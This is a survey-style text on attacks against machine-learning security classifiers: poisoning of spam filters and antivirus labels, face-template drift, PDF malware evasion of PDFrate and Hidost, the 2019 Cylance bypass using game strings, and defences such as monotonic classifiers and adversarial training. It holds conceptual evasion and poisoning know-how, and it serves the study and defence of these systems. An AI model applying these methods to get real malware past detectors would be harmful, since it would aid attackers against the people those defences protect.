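Spammers have tried to corrupt training data on a large scale. Bursztein (2018), in *Attacks against machine learning*, wrote that some of the most advanced spammer groups regularly reported huge amounts of spam to Google's Gmail as "not spam". There were at least four large attempts between the end of November 2017 and early 2018. He did not say how much extra spam reached inboxes, so his account is good evidence that spammers think poisoning is worth the effort, but weaker evidence that it works.

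Other providers had met the problem earlier. In 2010 Microsoft sued a group of alleged spammers, claiming that they had opened millions of Hotmail accounts and hired people to mark spam as legitimate (Scarrow, 2010, *Using All the Tools at Our Disposal to Stop Spam Scams*). Ramachandran, Dasgupta and colleagues (2011), in *Spam or ham?*, studied four months of votes at a large webmail provider. They found spammers using hijacked accounts to vote "not spam" on incoming spam, which meant the provider took longer to block the machines sending it. Their detection method identified 1.1 million accounts that were probably taking part, with a false-positive rate of 0.17%.

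Bursztein recommended limiting how many training examples any one user or internet address can contribute. This works less well against someone who controls a million accounts. He also advised running each new classifier alongside the old one on the same mail to see how far their decisions differ. The new classifier should be released only if it also correctly classifies a fixed set of known attacks and normal messages. This test has the same weakness as RONI, because it can reveal damage only to the kinds of mail in the set.

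### Moving a face template

Some biometric systems learn without human labels. Faces change with age, so a system may update a user's stored template with images it has recently accepted. It uses its own confident matches as labels, so anyone who can produce a confident match can add to the template.

Roli and colleagues, at the University of Cagliari, tested this on the simple face verifier whose template is the average of five photographs. A new image that is similar enough to the template replaces the oldest of the five. An update usually requires greater similarity than acceptance does, so the system should learn only from images that match with high confidence. The attacker claims to be the victim and shows the camera a series of printed faces, each close enough to the current template to trigger an update but a little more like his own face.

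A simplified example with faces as points on a line shows why this works. The victim is at 0 and the attacker at 7. The template is the average of five stored images, which all start at 0. The system accepts any face within 3 of the template and updates the template with any face within 2. The attacker submits a face at 2, which moves the template to 0.4. He can now submit one at 2.4, which moves it to about 0.9. After six submissions the template is at about 3.6, and the system rejects the victim. After seven it is at about 4.2, close enough for the attacker to get in with his own face. No single submission looked suspicious, because the system compared each one with a template that the previous ones had moved.

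The Cagliari experiment followed one attacker and one victim over about 14 submissions. Halfway through, the system accepted the attacker's real face at a high rate, although the template was still a mixture of the two people. Its acceptance rate for the victim fell quickly over the same period. The victim gets locked out because the template is a single average, which cannot stay close to his face while moving towards someone else's. Roli and colleagues note that storing several templates for each user reduces this side effect. It might also make the intrusion harder to notice, since a victim who can still log in has no reason to report a problem.

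An attacker who knew the template and the thresholds needed fewer submissions. An attacker who did not know them could start from a photograph of the victim, such as one from a social network, if it was similar enough to trigger the first update. The attacker needs fakes only while he is moving the template. Afterwards he shows the camera his own face, which a check for printed photographs will not flag. Results from one pair of faces and one simple recognition method cannot establish how often the attack would succeed, but any system that updates itself from its own matches and keeps no fixed reference image could drift in this way.

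### Antivirus verdicts as training labels

Designers of malware detectors cannot examine millions of files by hand, so they take labels from antivirus products, as Joyce and colleagues did for EMBER2024. Antivirus companies also take verdicts from one another. KrebsOnSecurity (2015), a security news site, described an experiment from about 2010 in which a German computer magazine created ten harmless files and told VirusTotal that Kaspersky's product detected them as malicious. Within a week and a half, as many as 14 companies had declared the files dangerous. Dr.Web, an antivirus company, said it sent slightly altered clean files to a testing laboratory with a note saying they were harmless. Seven products flagged the files at first, and half of all the products did a week later.

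EMBER2024's five-product rule for malicious files assumes that the five products reached their verdicts independently, but they may not have if their vendors copy competitors.

Attackers have exploited this sharing. Jia and Batchelder (2013), in *Working together to defeat attacks against AV automation*, reported that on 7 March 2013 Microsoft's antivirus flagged three clean programs, including a Brother printer installer. The error affected hundreds of thousands of customers and took Microsoft up to eight hours to correct. The day before, someone had fed Microsoft's automated system hundreds of clean files containing fragments of the patterns that antivirus products search for. Batchelder and Jia's conference slides, *Immunity from antimalware automation attacks* (2013), added that many other companies passed these files on and flagged them too. About 2,000 junk files with similar fragments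 followed from late April. Two of the crafted files ended up in the collection that the testing organisation AV-Test used to compare products that August.

Nobody has established who was responsible. Former Kaspersky employees told Reuters anonymously that the company had sabotaged rivals in this way. Its chief executive denied the allegation, and Kaspersky Lab (2015) said that it had itself suffered similar false positives in 2012, caused by an unknown source.

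These attacks targeted the antivirus products themselves. In *Weaponizing Ground Truth*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied how the resulting labels affect a machine-learning detector trained on them. Antivirus products often search for specific byte patterns, so changing a few bytes can reverse their verdict. A learned detector usually combines measurements of the whole file, which the same change barely affects. If many slightly different copies of a harmless program enter the training set labelled "malicious", the detector will tend to flag the original program as well. Mislabelled copies of a malicious program can likewise teach it to let the original through.

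Researchers trained eight detectors of different designs on a collection of 241,070 Windows files and chose 30 malicious and 30 harmless programs as targets. They added altered copies of each target to the training data, using labels from thirteen antivirus products. The detectors misclassified an average of 92% of the original programs with 100 copies of each target, and 56% with five copies. The 100 copies of one target made up 0.06% of the training data, but the copies of all 60 targets together made up 3.7%. The detectors did almost as well on clean test files as they had before the poisoning, so an ordinary accuracy test would not have revealed the problem. Six published defences against poisoning reduced the attack's success rate only to between 82% and 87%.

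Earlier work on Android, AndroVenom, made antivirus products flag harmless apps by adding malicious files to them in a place that common learned detectors do not read. Yang and colleagues' attack does not depend on detectors ignoring part of an app, and it works in both directions, at least in the laboratory.

On VirusTotal, the alterations were enough to reverse the label only for harmless programs. The 30 altered harmless programs went from no detections to an average of 26, far above the five that EMBER2024 requires for a malicious label. The 30 altered malicious programs dropped from 52 detections to 29, so a dataset builder would still label them malicious. The test is therefore much stronger evidence that harmless software could be labeled malicious than that malware could pass as clean. Yang and colleagues also put every poisoned file into the training set themselves. A real dataset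 builder might remove near-duplicates, check where files came from or rescan them later, and the team did not measure how much these precautions would help.

### Why retraining both helps and harms

A defender who stops retraining keeps a classifier that attackers have already learned to evade. Taylor and colleagues wrote that a phishing campaign against a bank's customers can change its wording and senders every hour, so a filter must adapt quickly from a few examples. But if a few examples can change the filter, an attacker needs to supply only a few. Adapting quickly also leaves less time to check the examples. Microsoft had automated its analysis because malware was plentiful and short-lived. In March 2013, its customers had false detections one day after the crafted files arrived.

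Waiting allows time to discover errors. The 30-day wait that Joyce and colleagues used for benign files is reasonable for a research collection, but a spam filter that waited a month would miss most of a campaign that changes hourly.

The same email can evade a filter and later poison it. When the defender retrains the filter on spam padded with innocent words, the filter gives those words less weight as signs of legitimate mail. This helps it catch the next padded advertisement, but also makes it more likely to block legitimate emails that contain the words. With enough padded spam, retraining produces a mild form of the dictionary attack, whether or not the spammer intended it.

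Keeping the classifier secret helps more against evasion than against poisoning. Kaspersky wrote on its research site, Securelist, that it considered poisoning far more dangerous than evasion for one of its anti-spam models. Spammers cannot query that model directly and see its outputs, because it is one component of a larger system. But they can poison it without seeing any outputs if they can get their emails into its training data.

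## Malicious PDF files that evade learned detectors

PDFrate was an online service for checking PDF files. Unlike Kaspersky's anti-spam model, it returned an exact score to anyone who uploaded a file, and its designers had published most of its features. Researchers could therefore use it to measure how much knowledge of a detector and feedback from it help an attacker.

A malicious PDF uses a programming error in the software that displays it, such as Adobe Reader, to run the attacker's code when the victim opens the file. The exploit, which is the part of the file that triggers the error, is often written in JavaScript code, which PDF files can contain.

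### How PDFrate classifies a document

Smutz and Stavrou (2012), in *Malicious PDF Detection using Metadata and Structural Features*, designed PDFrate to classify a file without analysing the exploit. It computes 202 numbers that describe how the file is built, including counts of fonts, pages and JavaScript markers, the total number of pixels in the images, the lengths of the author and title fields, and the position of the last layout box. It finds them by searching the raw bytes for text patterns, without working out the document's structure as a PDF reader would. This is fast and works on damaged files, which many other tools fail on.

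The classifier is a random forest, a set of 1,000 decision trees. Each tree applies a series of tests to the features, such as whether the file has more than a certain number of fonts, and then classifies the file as malicious or benign. The trees differ because each one learns from a different random sample of files and considers only 43 randomly chosen features for each test. The file's score is the share of trees that classify it as malicious, and the usual threshold is 50%.

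Smutz and Stavrou trained the forest on 5,000 harmless and 5,000 malicious files from Contagio, a public collection. In cross-validation it detected 4,990 of the malicious files and raised four false alarms. They then tested it on 100,000 files from a university network, of which 297 were malicious. It detected all 297 and raised 243 false alarms, so a little over half of its alarms were real.

Accuracy was this high largely because malicious PDFs differ from ordinary ones in ways unrelated to the harm they do. *Towards Adversarial Malware Detection* (2018), a survey of attacks that use PDFs, notes that malicious files typically have fewer pages and much less content. An exploit needs no text, so its author rarely includes any, and a file without text has no fonts. Office software, by contrast, adds fonts, dates and an author's name to nearly every document it produces.

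The cross-validation was also easier than it looks. Smutz and Stavrou used antivirus names to group similar files, and 4,802 of the malicious training files fell into only 812 groups, so many test files closely resembled files in the training part. The university test is better evidence, since only 6 of its 31 groups of ordinary malware had also occurred in training, but nobody had made those files to evade PDFrate.

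Smutz and Stavrou tested their classifier, PDFrate, against a simulated attacker by overwriting the six most important feature values of malicious files with values typical of harmless ones. The error rate rose from 0.14% to 22.3%, with the classifier missing over 40% of the malicious files, which made up half the total. As a defence, they altered 1% of the training data in the same way, and the error rate on disguised files fell from 26% to about 1%. They concluded that PDFrate could resist an attacker who knew its features, method and training data. However, they had changed only the feature values, not the files themselves, and they acknowledged that some of the resulting combinations might be illogical.

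### What the attacker has to know

Šrndić and Laskov (2014), in *Practical Evasion of a Learning-Based Classifier*, attacked the running service with real files. They compared four attackers, all of whom knew how to compute 135 of the features. Some also knew the learning method, the training files or both. Attackers without the training files used PDFs from VirusTotal and Google searches instead.

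None of the attacks could change more than 68 of PDFrate's features, and 33 of those could only be increased. To change them, the attacks added text to a part of the file that PDF readers skip but PDFrate's pattern search includes. The exploit therefore still worked, which Šrndić and Laskov checked with Wepawet, a service that analyses malicious PDFs.

The attacker chooses the new feature values in one of two ways. In mimicry, he copies the values of a harmless file. He tries 30 harmless files and keeps the version that scores lowest on a classifier he has trained himself. The second method uses a stand-in classifier whose score changes smoothly with the features, because the method does not work directly on a random forest, whose score changes in jumps. The attacker follows the slope towards lower scores while staying close to the values of real harmless files. With either method he uploads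 only the finished file, so PDFrate's operator does not see a series of test files.

The 100 malicious files in the test came from PDFrate's training data, and 97 of them originally scored 100%. The table gives the median score after the best attack at each level of attacker knowledge.

| What the attacker knows | Median score after the attack |
|---|---|
| Features only | about 33% |
| Features and learning method | 37% |
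| Features and training files | 29% |
| Features, learning method and training files | 28% |

The second figure is higher than the first because Šrndić and Laskov tried only mimicry at that level. An attacker who knew only the features and used mimicry lowered the median to 42%. In every other case, at least three quarters of the files would have passed a 50% threshold.

Knowing the two-thirds of the features that had been disclosed was therefore enough for most of the effect. Šrndić and Laskov concluded that designers who rely on hand-picked features like PDFrate's have to keep most of them secret. PDFrate was an easy target in some respects, since its operators did not retrain it. A defender who knew about the added text could also detect it easily.

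### An automatic search for working variants

*Automatically Evading Classifiers* (Xu, Qi and Evans, 2016) presents EvadeML, a program that changes the objects that make up a PDF, such as pages, fonts and scripts, instead of adding text. It needs only the detector's score and a rough idea of what kind of features the detector uses.

EvadeML makes 48 variants of a malicious PDF by randomly deleting objects, or by inserting or substituting objects from three harmless PDFs. The detector scores each variant, and a sandbox (an isolated virtual machine) opens it in an old version of Adobe's reader and records its network activity. EvadeML discards any variant that no longer contacts the same addresses as the original, because its exploit has stopped working. It then changes the most promising variants again, for up to 20 generations. It also reuses sequences of changes that worked on earlier files.

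Xu and colleagues ran it against Šrndić and Laskov's copy of PDFrate and against Hidost, a detector that Šrndić had helped design and that was meant to resist evasion. A PDF's objects form a tree, and Hidost records which of 6,087 common paths through such trees occur in the file. *Detection of Malicious PDF Files Based on Hierarchical Document Structure*, which introduced this method, describes it as judging documents by the side effects of malicious content.

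The starting files also came from Contagio. Of its 10,980 malicious PDFs, 1,384 distinct files showed network activity in the sandbox and still worked after the program took them apart and reassembled them. PDFrate detected 1,378 of these, but it had been trained on files from the same collection. Hidost detected only 502, even before EvadeML had altered them. The experiment used the 500 files that both detectors detected.

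For each of 500 malicious PDF files, EvadeML found a working variant that evaded PDFrate and, in a separate run, one that evaded Hidost. On one desktop computer, this took about six days for PDFrate and two for Hidost. Inserting a single page got 155 of the files past PDFrate. In one example, new pages lowered PDFrate's score from 99.8% to 43%, mainly because they raised the number of fonts from 0 to 70.

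Hidost's designers reported that the strongest mimicry attack they could conceive raised the number of missed files only from 28 to 30 out of 5,000. They assumed that an attacker could add objects but not remove them. Most of the 2,859 variants that evaded Hidost involved removals, but 761 only added objects, so the designers' test was too weak even for an attacker who could only add them.

The detectors' features strongly affected whether variants evaded both. For 388 of the 500 files, variants that EvadeML made to evade Hidost also evaded PDFrate, which it had not queried in that run. Variants made to evade PDFrate also evaded Hidost for only two files. An attacker who cannot query a detector may be able to develop variants against another one, but only if the changes affect the features of both.

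The experiment gave the attacker unlimited queries to a detector that never learned from them, and each query returned an exact score. Xu and colleagues expected their search to be much harder without the score. *Evading Classifiers by Morphing in the Dark* (2017) proposed a substitute for the score that needs only the detector's verdict. The attacker makes random changes to a file, counting how many it takes for the detector to accept the file and how many it takes to break the exploit. The attacker uses these counts to judge which variants are closer to success.

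All 500 files used one of two old flaws in Adobe's reader. Xu and colleagues had to leave out most of the collection because those files showed no malicious network activity in their sandbox. They argued that this would not hinder a real attacker, who can set up a test environment for his own malware. Even so, the 100% success rate comes from a narrow sample of exploits.

### From features back to files

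Smutz and Stavrou altered feature values, while Šrndić and Laskov, and later Xu and colleagues, altered the files themselves. Let z be a malicious file and φ(z) the list of feature values that the detector computes from it. An attack on the features looks for a list x′ that the classifier accepts as harmless. It is a threat only if the attacker can also produce a file z′ that does the same harm as z and whose features φ(z′) are close enough to x′ for the classifier to accept the file.

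Finding z′ is the inverse mapping problem. It is difficult because φ discards most of the file and no procedure reverses it. Many files can share one list of values, and some lists match no possible file. In an example from Šrndić and Laskov, the attack produced a list specifying a PDF with a size of -426,760 bytes, format version -4, and an author field of length zero that contained eleven characters. The file they built from this list had 26,782 bytes and an eleven-character author field.

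Features also depend on one another. When an attacker inserts a page to raise the font count, the file gets larger and the relative positions of other objects change, whether or not that helps the attack. In *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (2019), Pierazzi and colleagues called these unplanned changes side-effect features. The problem space is the set of real objects, such as files, while the feature space contains the numbers that represent them.

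Pierazzi and colleagues also set out four conditions that a real attack must meet, summarised in *REPLICANT* (McFadden, Tsingenopoulos and colleagues, 2026). The attacker must be able to make the changes in practice. The altered file must still do what the original did. It should look plausible to a person who inspects it. The changes must also survive any processing that the defender applies before classification.

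The two attacks on PDFrate have different weaknesses. Šrndić and Laskov's added text cannot damage the exploit, but the defender can remove it before classification by deleting everything that a PDF reader would skip. Many of Xu and colleagues' changes would survive this because they are part of the document's structure, but a person might find it odd to see pages from an unrelated report in an invoice.

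For an attacker modifying Android malware, the main difficulty is removing features. Detectors often record only whether an app has a certain permission or calls a certain system function. The attacker can usually add a permission or call, but removing one may mean deleting code that the malware needs.

### Features that an attack cannot drop

Liang Tong and colleagues used the term "conserved features" for features that an attack needs in order to work. If a detector relies on them, an attacker who removes them to avoid detection also disables the exploit.

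It is easy to misjudge which features are hard for attackers to change. Smutz and Stavrou thought the JavaScript features might be, because a script is often the most practical way to trigger an exploit. But the number of JavaScript markers fell in 10,728 of the 16,985 working variants that evaded PDFrate. PDFrate counted a keyword that normally labels a script, but Adobe's reader would run the script without the label, so a variant could drop the keyword and keep the script the exploit needed.

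A conserved feature may be a poor detector by itself, even when it is measured correctly. Some exploits, for example, don't use JavaScript, while some harmless PDFs contain it. When Smutz and Stavrou ran an older tool, PJScan, on their training files, it extracted a script from 5% of the harmless ones. Flagging every PDF with a script would therefore produce a false-positive rate of at least 5%, far above PDFrate's 0.24% on the university's files.

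Xu and colleagues recommended features based on a deeper analysis of what the file does, and Šrndić and Laskov suggested short sequences taken from the malicious code. Many designers still use the older kind of feature. The 170 features in *PDFInspect* (Sharmila and Tiwari, 2026) include fonts, embedded images and the characters in the author and title fields, along with newer measures of how the words in the text are connected.

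### Training on evasive examples

A designer can also keep the same features and train the detector on disguised malware. Smutz and Stavrou had done this by altering the feature values of malicious files, and Šrndić and Laskov tested the resulting detector against actual disguised PDF files.

The results from the altered numbers were misleading about both the attack and the defence. When Šrndić and Laskov built real PDFs for the same attack, it had little effect on accuracy. They could change only five of the ten most important features, and each change disturbed others. The defence gave no protection against their mimicry attack, and accuracy on those files fell below 10%. The classifier resisted the mimicry attack when it was trained on examples of it, but this requires the defender to predict the right attack, which Šrndić and Laskov considered unrealistic in practice.

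McFadden and colleagues built their training examples from changes that an attacker could really make to an Android app. Their program, also called REPLICANT, inserts code fragments taken from harmless apps. It trains against a stand-in detector, learning by trial and error which fragments to add and when to submit the app to the real target. The target returns only its verdict, and the program can submit each app up to 20 times.

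The tests of REPLICANT covered seven kinds of detector and three sets of features, using only malware that all seven detectors had caught. Across all combinations of stand-in and target, REPLICANT got 78.8% of the malware through, compared with 65.2% for the best earlier attack and 59.4% for a version that chose fragments at random. A supply of harmless code thus accounts for much of the success, even when the fragments are chosen at random.

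A weak attack can make a detector look secure. When the stand-in and the target were of the same type, the three earlier attacks got between 14.5% and 34% of malware past a detector called DRMD, while REPLICANT got 90.2% past it with the same fragments.

McFadden and colleagues hardened detectors over 15 rounds. In each round, they trained a new attacking program against the detector, added all the evasive variants it found to the training data, and retrained the detector. Even with access to the detector's scores, the attacker succeeded against the hardened detectors less than 17% of the time. Detectors hardened with variants from APG, the best of the earlier attacks, were more than five times as vulnerable to REPLICANT as those hardened with REPLICANT's own variants, although both attacks drew on the same fragments. McFadden and colleagues credit the variety of their examples, which they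 collected throughout each attacker's training and not just at the end.

This is a stronger result than PDFrate's defence achieved, because the protection extended to an attack that the defender had not trained on. However, the protection weakened as attackers gained fragments that were not in the defender's collection. The fragments also only add code, so the results give little evidence of how the defence would perform against an attacker who rewrites or removes parts of the malware. Another limitation is that McFadden and colleagues calculated in advance how each fragment would change the features, instead of building and running every altered app as Xu and colleagues had done with PDFs.

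Hardening also has to be repeated when a detector is updated. When McFadden and colleagues updated a hardened detector on newer malware in the usual way, it regained its ability to detect that malware but became easier to evade. Adding a round of evasive variants to each update preserved both detection and resistance to evasion.

Other designers can now get ready-made variants for Windows. Košťál and Jureček (2026), in *Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type*, released about 78,000 altered malware files. They report that 98.35% of the larger of their two sets evades a classifier trained on EMBER, the predecessor of EMBER2024. However, that figure overstates the effect of the alterations, because the classifier had recognised only 42.1% of the source files before they were altered, and the set includes files that it had already missed.

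Variants made to evade one detector may also be poor training examples for another. In its designers' tests, AMG, one of the programs Košťál and Jureček used, got 53.84% of files past the EMBER classifier but only 2.31% past commercial antivirus products. Random changes got 11.65% past those products.

Training on evasive files can make a detector easier to evade if the files are mislabelled, which is a risk when the labels come from antivirus products. When Košťál and Jureček added evasive variants wrongly labelled as harmless, amounting to 0.5% of the training data, the evasion rate against the retrained classifier rose from 26.1% to 92.8%.

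## The 2019 bypass of the Cylance antivirus

The attacks on PDF detectors took place in laboratories or against a free online service, but in July 2019 Skylight Cyber, a security company in Sydney, bypassed a commercial antivirus product in a similar way. BlackBerry sold the product to businesses as CylancePROTECT and to home users as Smart Antivirus. Both editions relied on a neural network, a classifier that passes a file's features through several layers of weighted sums. Skylight found that the network scored many malicious programs as harmless once they contained enough text from a popular game.

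### What the researchers learned about the product

Cylance's neural network ran on the customer's own computer, so anyone who installed the product could score any number of files without the company knowing, whereas PDFrate's operators could see which files people uploaded. Skylight Cyber's *Cylance, I Kill You!* (2019) describes how the researchers, who said they were not experts in machine learning, obtained exact scores and worked out from the program's code what it measured.

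The product turned each file into about 7,000 features, many of which depended on the readable strings inside it. The network combined these features into 256 values, those into another 256, and those into one score, which ranged from -1000 for the most malicious files to +1000 for the most harmless.

A second mechanism could override the network's verdict. It held a few dozen entries for particular families of programs, including one for a well-known online game. A file that closely resembled one of these families got the verdict in that family's entry. Skylight guessed that Cylance had added the mechanism to correct mistakes quickly without retraining the network.

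The researchers first considered making malware resemble one of the trusted entries, but gave this up because the comparison used thousands of features, some of them very hard to change. They then reasoned that if Cylance had later retrained the network to recognise the game among these entries as harmless, the network might have learned to treat the game's text as a sign that a program is safe. Text is also the easiest thing to add to a program, since a program can contain text that it never uses.

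They tried this on Mimikatz, a tool that steals Windows passwords. Cylance had scored a slightly altered copy at -852. After they added the game's text, the copy scored +999, although its harmful code was unchanged.

### How many files passed

Skylight reported that the method also worked on all ten of the most common malware programs of May 2019. It then tested 384 malicious files from online collections. The network classified 340 of them (88.54%) as harmless, with an average score of 750.

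Other accounts give lower figures. SecurityWeek's *BlackBerry Cylance Downplays, Patches Antivirus Bypass* put Skylight's success rate at over 83%. The CERT Coordination Center (2019), in *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass*, put it at about 85% and reported that Cylance's own tests found 50%. Cylance may have used different files or a weaker version of the attack. The center, which publishes warnings about software flaws, thought the attack would take little effort either way. Even at 50%, a malware author with a copy of the product could check in advance whether the added text worked for his own program.

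### What the vendor changed and disputed

Skylight published its findings without first giving Cylance a chance to fix the problem, though it held back the name of the game until September. In its first statement, reproduced in SC Media's *Researchers bypass Cylance's AI-based AV solution*, Cylance confirmed that attackers could use the flaw to bypass the product's anti-malware component. Three days after the disclosure, BlackBerry (2019) objected to Skylight's term "universal bypass", saying that the technique got past one of several anti-malware components, and only in certain circumstances.

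BlackBerry added controls to detect manipulated features and keep them from affecting the score. It also adjusted the model to detect when certain features carried too much weight in a file's result, and it removed the features that were easiest to tamper with.

In September, BlackBerry's *bypass remediation independently validated* (2019) announced that SE Labs, a testing company BlackBerry had asked to check the repair, had altered common malware with Skylight's technique and others, and that the new version detected every altered file. This is reasonable evidence that the repair worked against the known attack, but the announcement gives neither the number of files nor a false-positive rate. A detector can catch all padded malware if it also flags many harmless programs that contain the same text. That same month, Skylight said it had been unable to check the business edition but that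 the bypass still worked on the home edition.

The CERT Coordination Center expected the update to stop Skylight's strings from working and make similar ones harder to find. But it thought the remaining features "almost certainly" left enough room for tampering, because attackers had fooled similar neural networks in image recognition. It also expected Skylight's method of finding features to work on other companies' products. A later test supports this concern. According to MITRE's *ATLAS* (2020), a catalogue of attacks on AI systems, Kaspersky's researchers attacked one of the company's own malware detection models in 2021. They knew the model's features but not its weights, and most of their altered files evaded it.

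MITRE lists the Cylance case as an exercise, meaning a demonstration by researchers, rather than an incident with victims. Accounts of the cause differ. PromptRiskDB's *Bypassing Cylance's AI Malware Detection*, a website's version of the case record, attributes the bypass to the second mechanism overruling the network. Skylight says that the list of trusted programs only suggested where to look, and that the added text changed the network's own score.

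### Evidence of innocence that anyone can copy

The design error was to treat content that an attacker can freely add as evidence that a file is harmless. Text from the game was a good sign of a harmless file in the training data, where it presumably occurred mostly in copies of the game, but malware authors could include it too.

Spammers exploit the same weakness when they add good words to their emails, but a large block of unrelated words may make a reader suspicious. Malware writers have more freedom because they can add text that the program never displays to its user.

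A detector can still use evidence that a file is harmless if an attacker cannot copy that evidence piece by piece. Many products keep an allowlist of known harmless files, identified by their hashes. A hash is a short code computed from the whole file, and changing or adding a single byte produces a different one. Copying text from the game into a malicious program therefore does not give that program the game's hash. However, every new version of the game needs a new entry on the allowlist. Cylance's list of trusted families avoided some of this work by accepting files that closely resembled those families, but the researchers still found that resemblance too hard to imitate.

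### Monotonic classifiers

A monotonic classifier rules out this kind of attack by never counting added content in a file's favour. Let x and x′ be the feature values of two files, and let f be the score, with higher values meaning more malicious. The condition, as *On Training Robust PDF Malware Classifiers* (2019) states it, is:

if x ≤ x′ in every feature, then f(x) ≤ f(x′)

If a malicious file already scores above the threshold, any file made by increasing its features must also score above it.

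Suppose a simple detector adds 3 points if a program writes code into other programs, adds 2 if it contains encrypted code, and subtracts 4 if it contains text from the game. It flags any file that scores 4 or more. A malicious program with the first two features scores 5, but adding the game's text lowers its score to 1. A monotonic version cannot use negative weights, so adding the text cannot lower the score below 5.

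The same example shows the drawback of the monotonic detector. Suppose the real game also writes code into other programs, to detect cheating, and encrypts part of its own code, to prevent copying. The ordinary detector gives it 1 point and lets it run, while the monotonic detector gives it 5 and raises a false alarm. Raising the threshold above 5 would let the game run, but also the malicious program.

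The condition protects against added content only if adding content can never lower a feature. A count of suspicious functions meets this requirement, but the encrypted share of a file does not, because adding plain text lowers it. *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* (2025) describes two ways to build a robust detector: use any classifier with only features that are hard to change, or use a monotonic classifier with only features that an attacker can increase but not decrease. It also proves that any robust classifier can be rewritten as a monotonic one if the designer transforms the features suitably. In principle, then, a monotonic detector can be as accurate as any other robust detector, but the designer has to find the right transformation.

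The measured drop in detection has been considerable. *Adversarially Robust Malware Detection Using Monotonic Classification* (Incer et al., 2018) describes a monotonic classifier trained and tested on over a million programs from VirusTotal. At a false-positive rate of 1%, it detected 62% of malicious files in a test that respected the order in which files appeared. This was about 13% less than an ordinary classifier with unrestricted features, which would therefore have detected about 71% if the 13% is a relative drop, or about 75% if it is a difference in percentage points.

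Several researchers have tried to reduce the loss of accuracy. Kouzemtchenko (2018), in *Defending Malware Classification Networks Against Adversarial Perturbations with Non-Negative Weight Restrictions*, built a monotonic neural network by forbidding negative weights, then loosened the restriction to regain accuracy. Once some weights can be negative, the guarantee no longer covers every addition. *On Training Robust PDF Malware Classifiers* limited its guarantee to malicious files. Incer and colleagues' condition also prevents additions from making harmless programs look less suspicious, which doesn't help against attackers.

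A more recent attempt changes how the detector combines evidence. In *More Is Never Less*, Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro (2026) observe that many detectors add up contributions from all the features in a file, so enough harmless features can outweigh the malicious ones. Their detector, MalSets, computes several learned measurements for each feature and keeps only the highest value of each across the file, much like the spam filter that flags an email if any one part looks like spam. An added feature can raise a maximum but never lower it, and the last stage of the classifier is also monotonic, so adding features can't lower the file's score. They report that the best current attacks never evaded monotonic detectors, even when the attacker knew everything about them, but that such detectors often lost much of their accuracy on ordinary files. They present MalSets as a way to reduce that loss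 of accuracy.

*Monotonic models for real-time dynamic malware detection* applies the same idea to records of what a program does when it runs. Each new line in the record can only raise the probability that the program is malicious, so adding harmless-looking actions doesn't help malware evade detection. The detector can also stop a program as soon as the probability passes the threshold, because nothing the program does later could lower it.

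None of these designs protects against an attacker who removes or disguises the malicious features. Microsoft said an attacker would have to do this to evade a monotonic model. It is harder than adding text, but it is possible, since most of the variants that evaded the PDF detector Hidost involved removing objects.

### The layers around the learned model

BlackBerry had a point when it said that Skylight had bypassed one component. *Windows Malware Detector as a Compound AI System* (Ponte, Demetrio and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual arrangement in commercial products, as far as outsiders can infer it. The product first checks a file against an allowlist and signatures, which are byte patterns from known malware. This takes hundredths of a second. If neither gives an answer, a learned model examines the file without running it. This static analysis takes a fraction of a second. Files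 that remain doubtful go to a sandbox, where a second model judges what they do when run. This dynamic analysis often takes several seconds per file.

Products also use information that is not in the file. A file, like an email sender, has a reputation, which is based on how many computers have it, how long it has existed and who signed it. With cloud checks, the customer's computer sends a file's hash or features to the vendor's servers, which the vendor can update immediately. BlackBerry corrected its cloud scoring before it had updated the software on customers' machines. Behaviour monitoring watches programs as they run on the user's computer. A program that starts encrypting thousands of documents still looks like ransomware, even if its file also contains text from a game.

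An attacker therefore needs more than a favourable score from the static model to infect a machine. The file also has to get past any mail or web filter, a person or program has to run it, and it has to carry out the attack before another layer of defence stops it.

Later layers of defense help only if they examine the files that earlier ones let through. In the system that Ponte and colleagues describe, the static model clears files that score below a lower threshold, blocks those above an upper one, and sends only the files in between to the sandbox. An attack as effective as Skylight's, which moved Mimikatz almost to the harmless end of Cylance's scale, would skip the sandbox in such a system.

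Skylight ran some of its modified tools on virtual machines protected by Cylance, and nothing stopped them. This makes the bypass more serious than a wrong score alone. However, BlackBerry listed memory defence, script control and device control among the product's other protections, and Skylight did not say whether these were switched on. It also did not report running all 384 files.

### Recent measurements of commercial products

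Static scanning remains a weak point in commercial products, though the weakness differs from Cylance's. In *Breaking the Black Box*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested the static scanners of 11 antivirus products on Windows malware. For 93.26% of the samples, the verdict depended on fewer than 20 byte positions in the file. The researchers trained a model for each product to predict those positions. Changing the predicted regions got an average of 83.78% of the malware past the scanners.

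Adding harmless content was much less effective. It could mislead a model trained to imitate an antivirus product, but the product itself still found its byte pattern and flagged the file. A signature for known malware is monotonic in this respect, because adding content elsewhere in the file doesn't cancel the match. The vendors' routine updates barely changed the byte patterns. After seven months, the models' agreement with the products had fallen by only 1.59%.

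These figures are for scanners that judged a file without running it. Yang and colleagues left out behavioural protection and concentrated on files whose detection depended on only a few positions in the file. They cite earlier research which found that static checks still provide most of the detection in commercial products, so the results matter even though they do not show how many of the files would have infected a protected computer.

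*Signature Knowledge Shielding* (2026), a later paper by the same team, proposes a way to make the important bytes harder to find. It adds approximate patterns to the scanner, which flags a file if either an original signature or an added pattern matches. The scanner keeps all its existing detections, and the extra matches confuse an attacker who is testing which bytes matter. In a prototype based on the open-source scanner ClamAV, the best known search method needed up to 283 times as many queries. The added patterns raised the false-positive rate by 0.0891 percentage points, or nearly 900 more false alarms per million harmless files. This test also covered only static scanning.

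Some products do run the files they receive. *Measuring and Explaining the Effects of Android App Transformations* (2025) tested this with apps that contained no malware themselves but downloaded it when they started. An engine that only scanned such an app would find no malicious code. The researchers used 2,000 malware samples and concluded from the VirusTotal results that one engine, Ikarus, had run the new apps. This is evidence about analysis on a company's servers, not about the protection a complete product gives on a user's phone.

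Antivirus vendors keep their detection pipelines secret, so Ponte and colleagues built a complete one to test. Their system, OBELISK, combines signatures, a static model and a dynamic model. Sending fewer files to the later stages saved a lot of computing and barely reduced accuracy on ordinary files. But it also gave attackers more ways to evade detection, and training the later models on fewer files weakened them further. Attackers who knew more about the system evaded it more effectively. The attacks targeted only the signatures and the static model, because no effective tools existed for disguising a file's behaviour from the dynamic model.

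None of these four studies ran evasive malware on a computer protected by a complete commercial product. Testing organisations publish detection and false-positive figures for commercial products, but they use fixed collections of files, so the figures do not measure how well a product resists an attacker who keeps changing a file until it passes.

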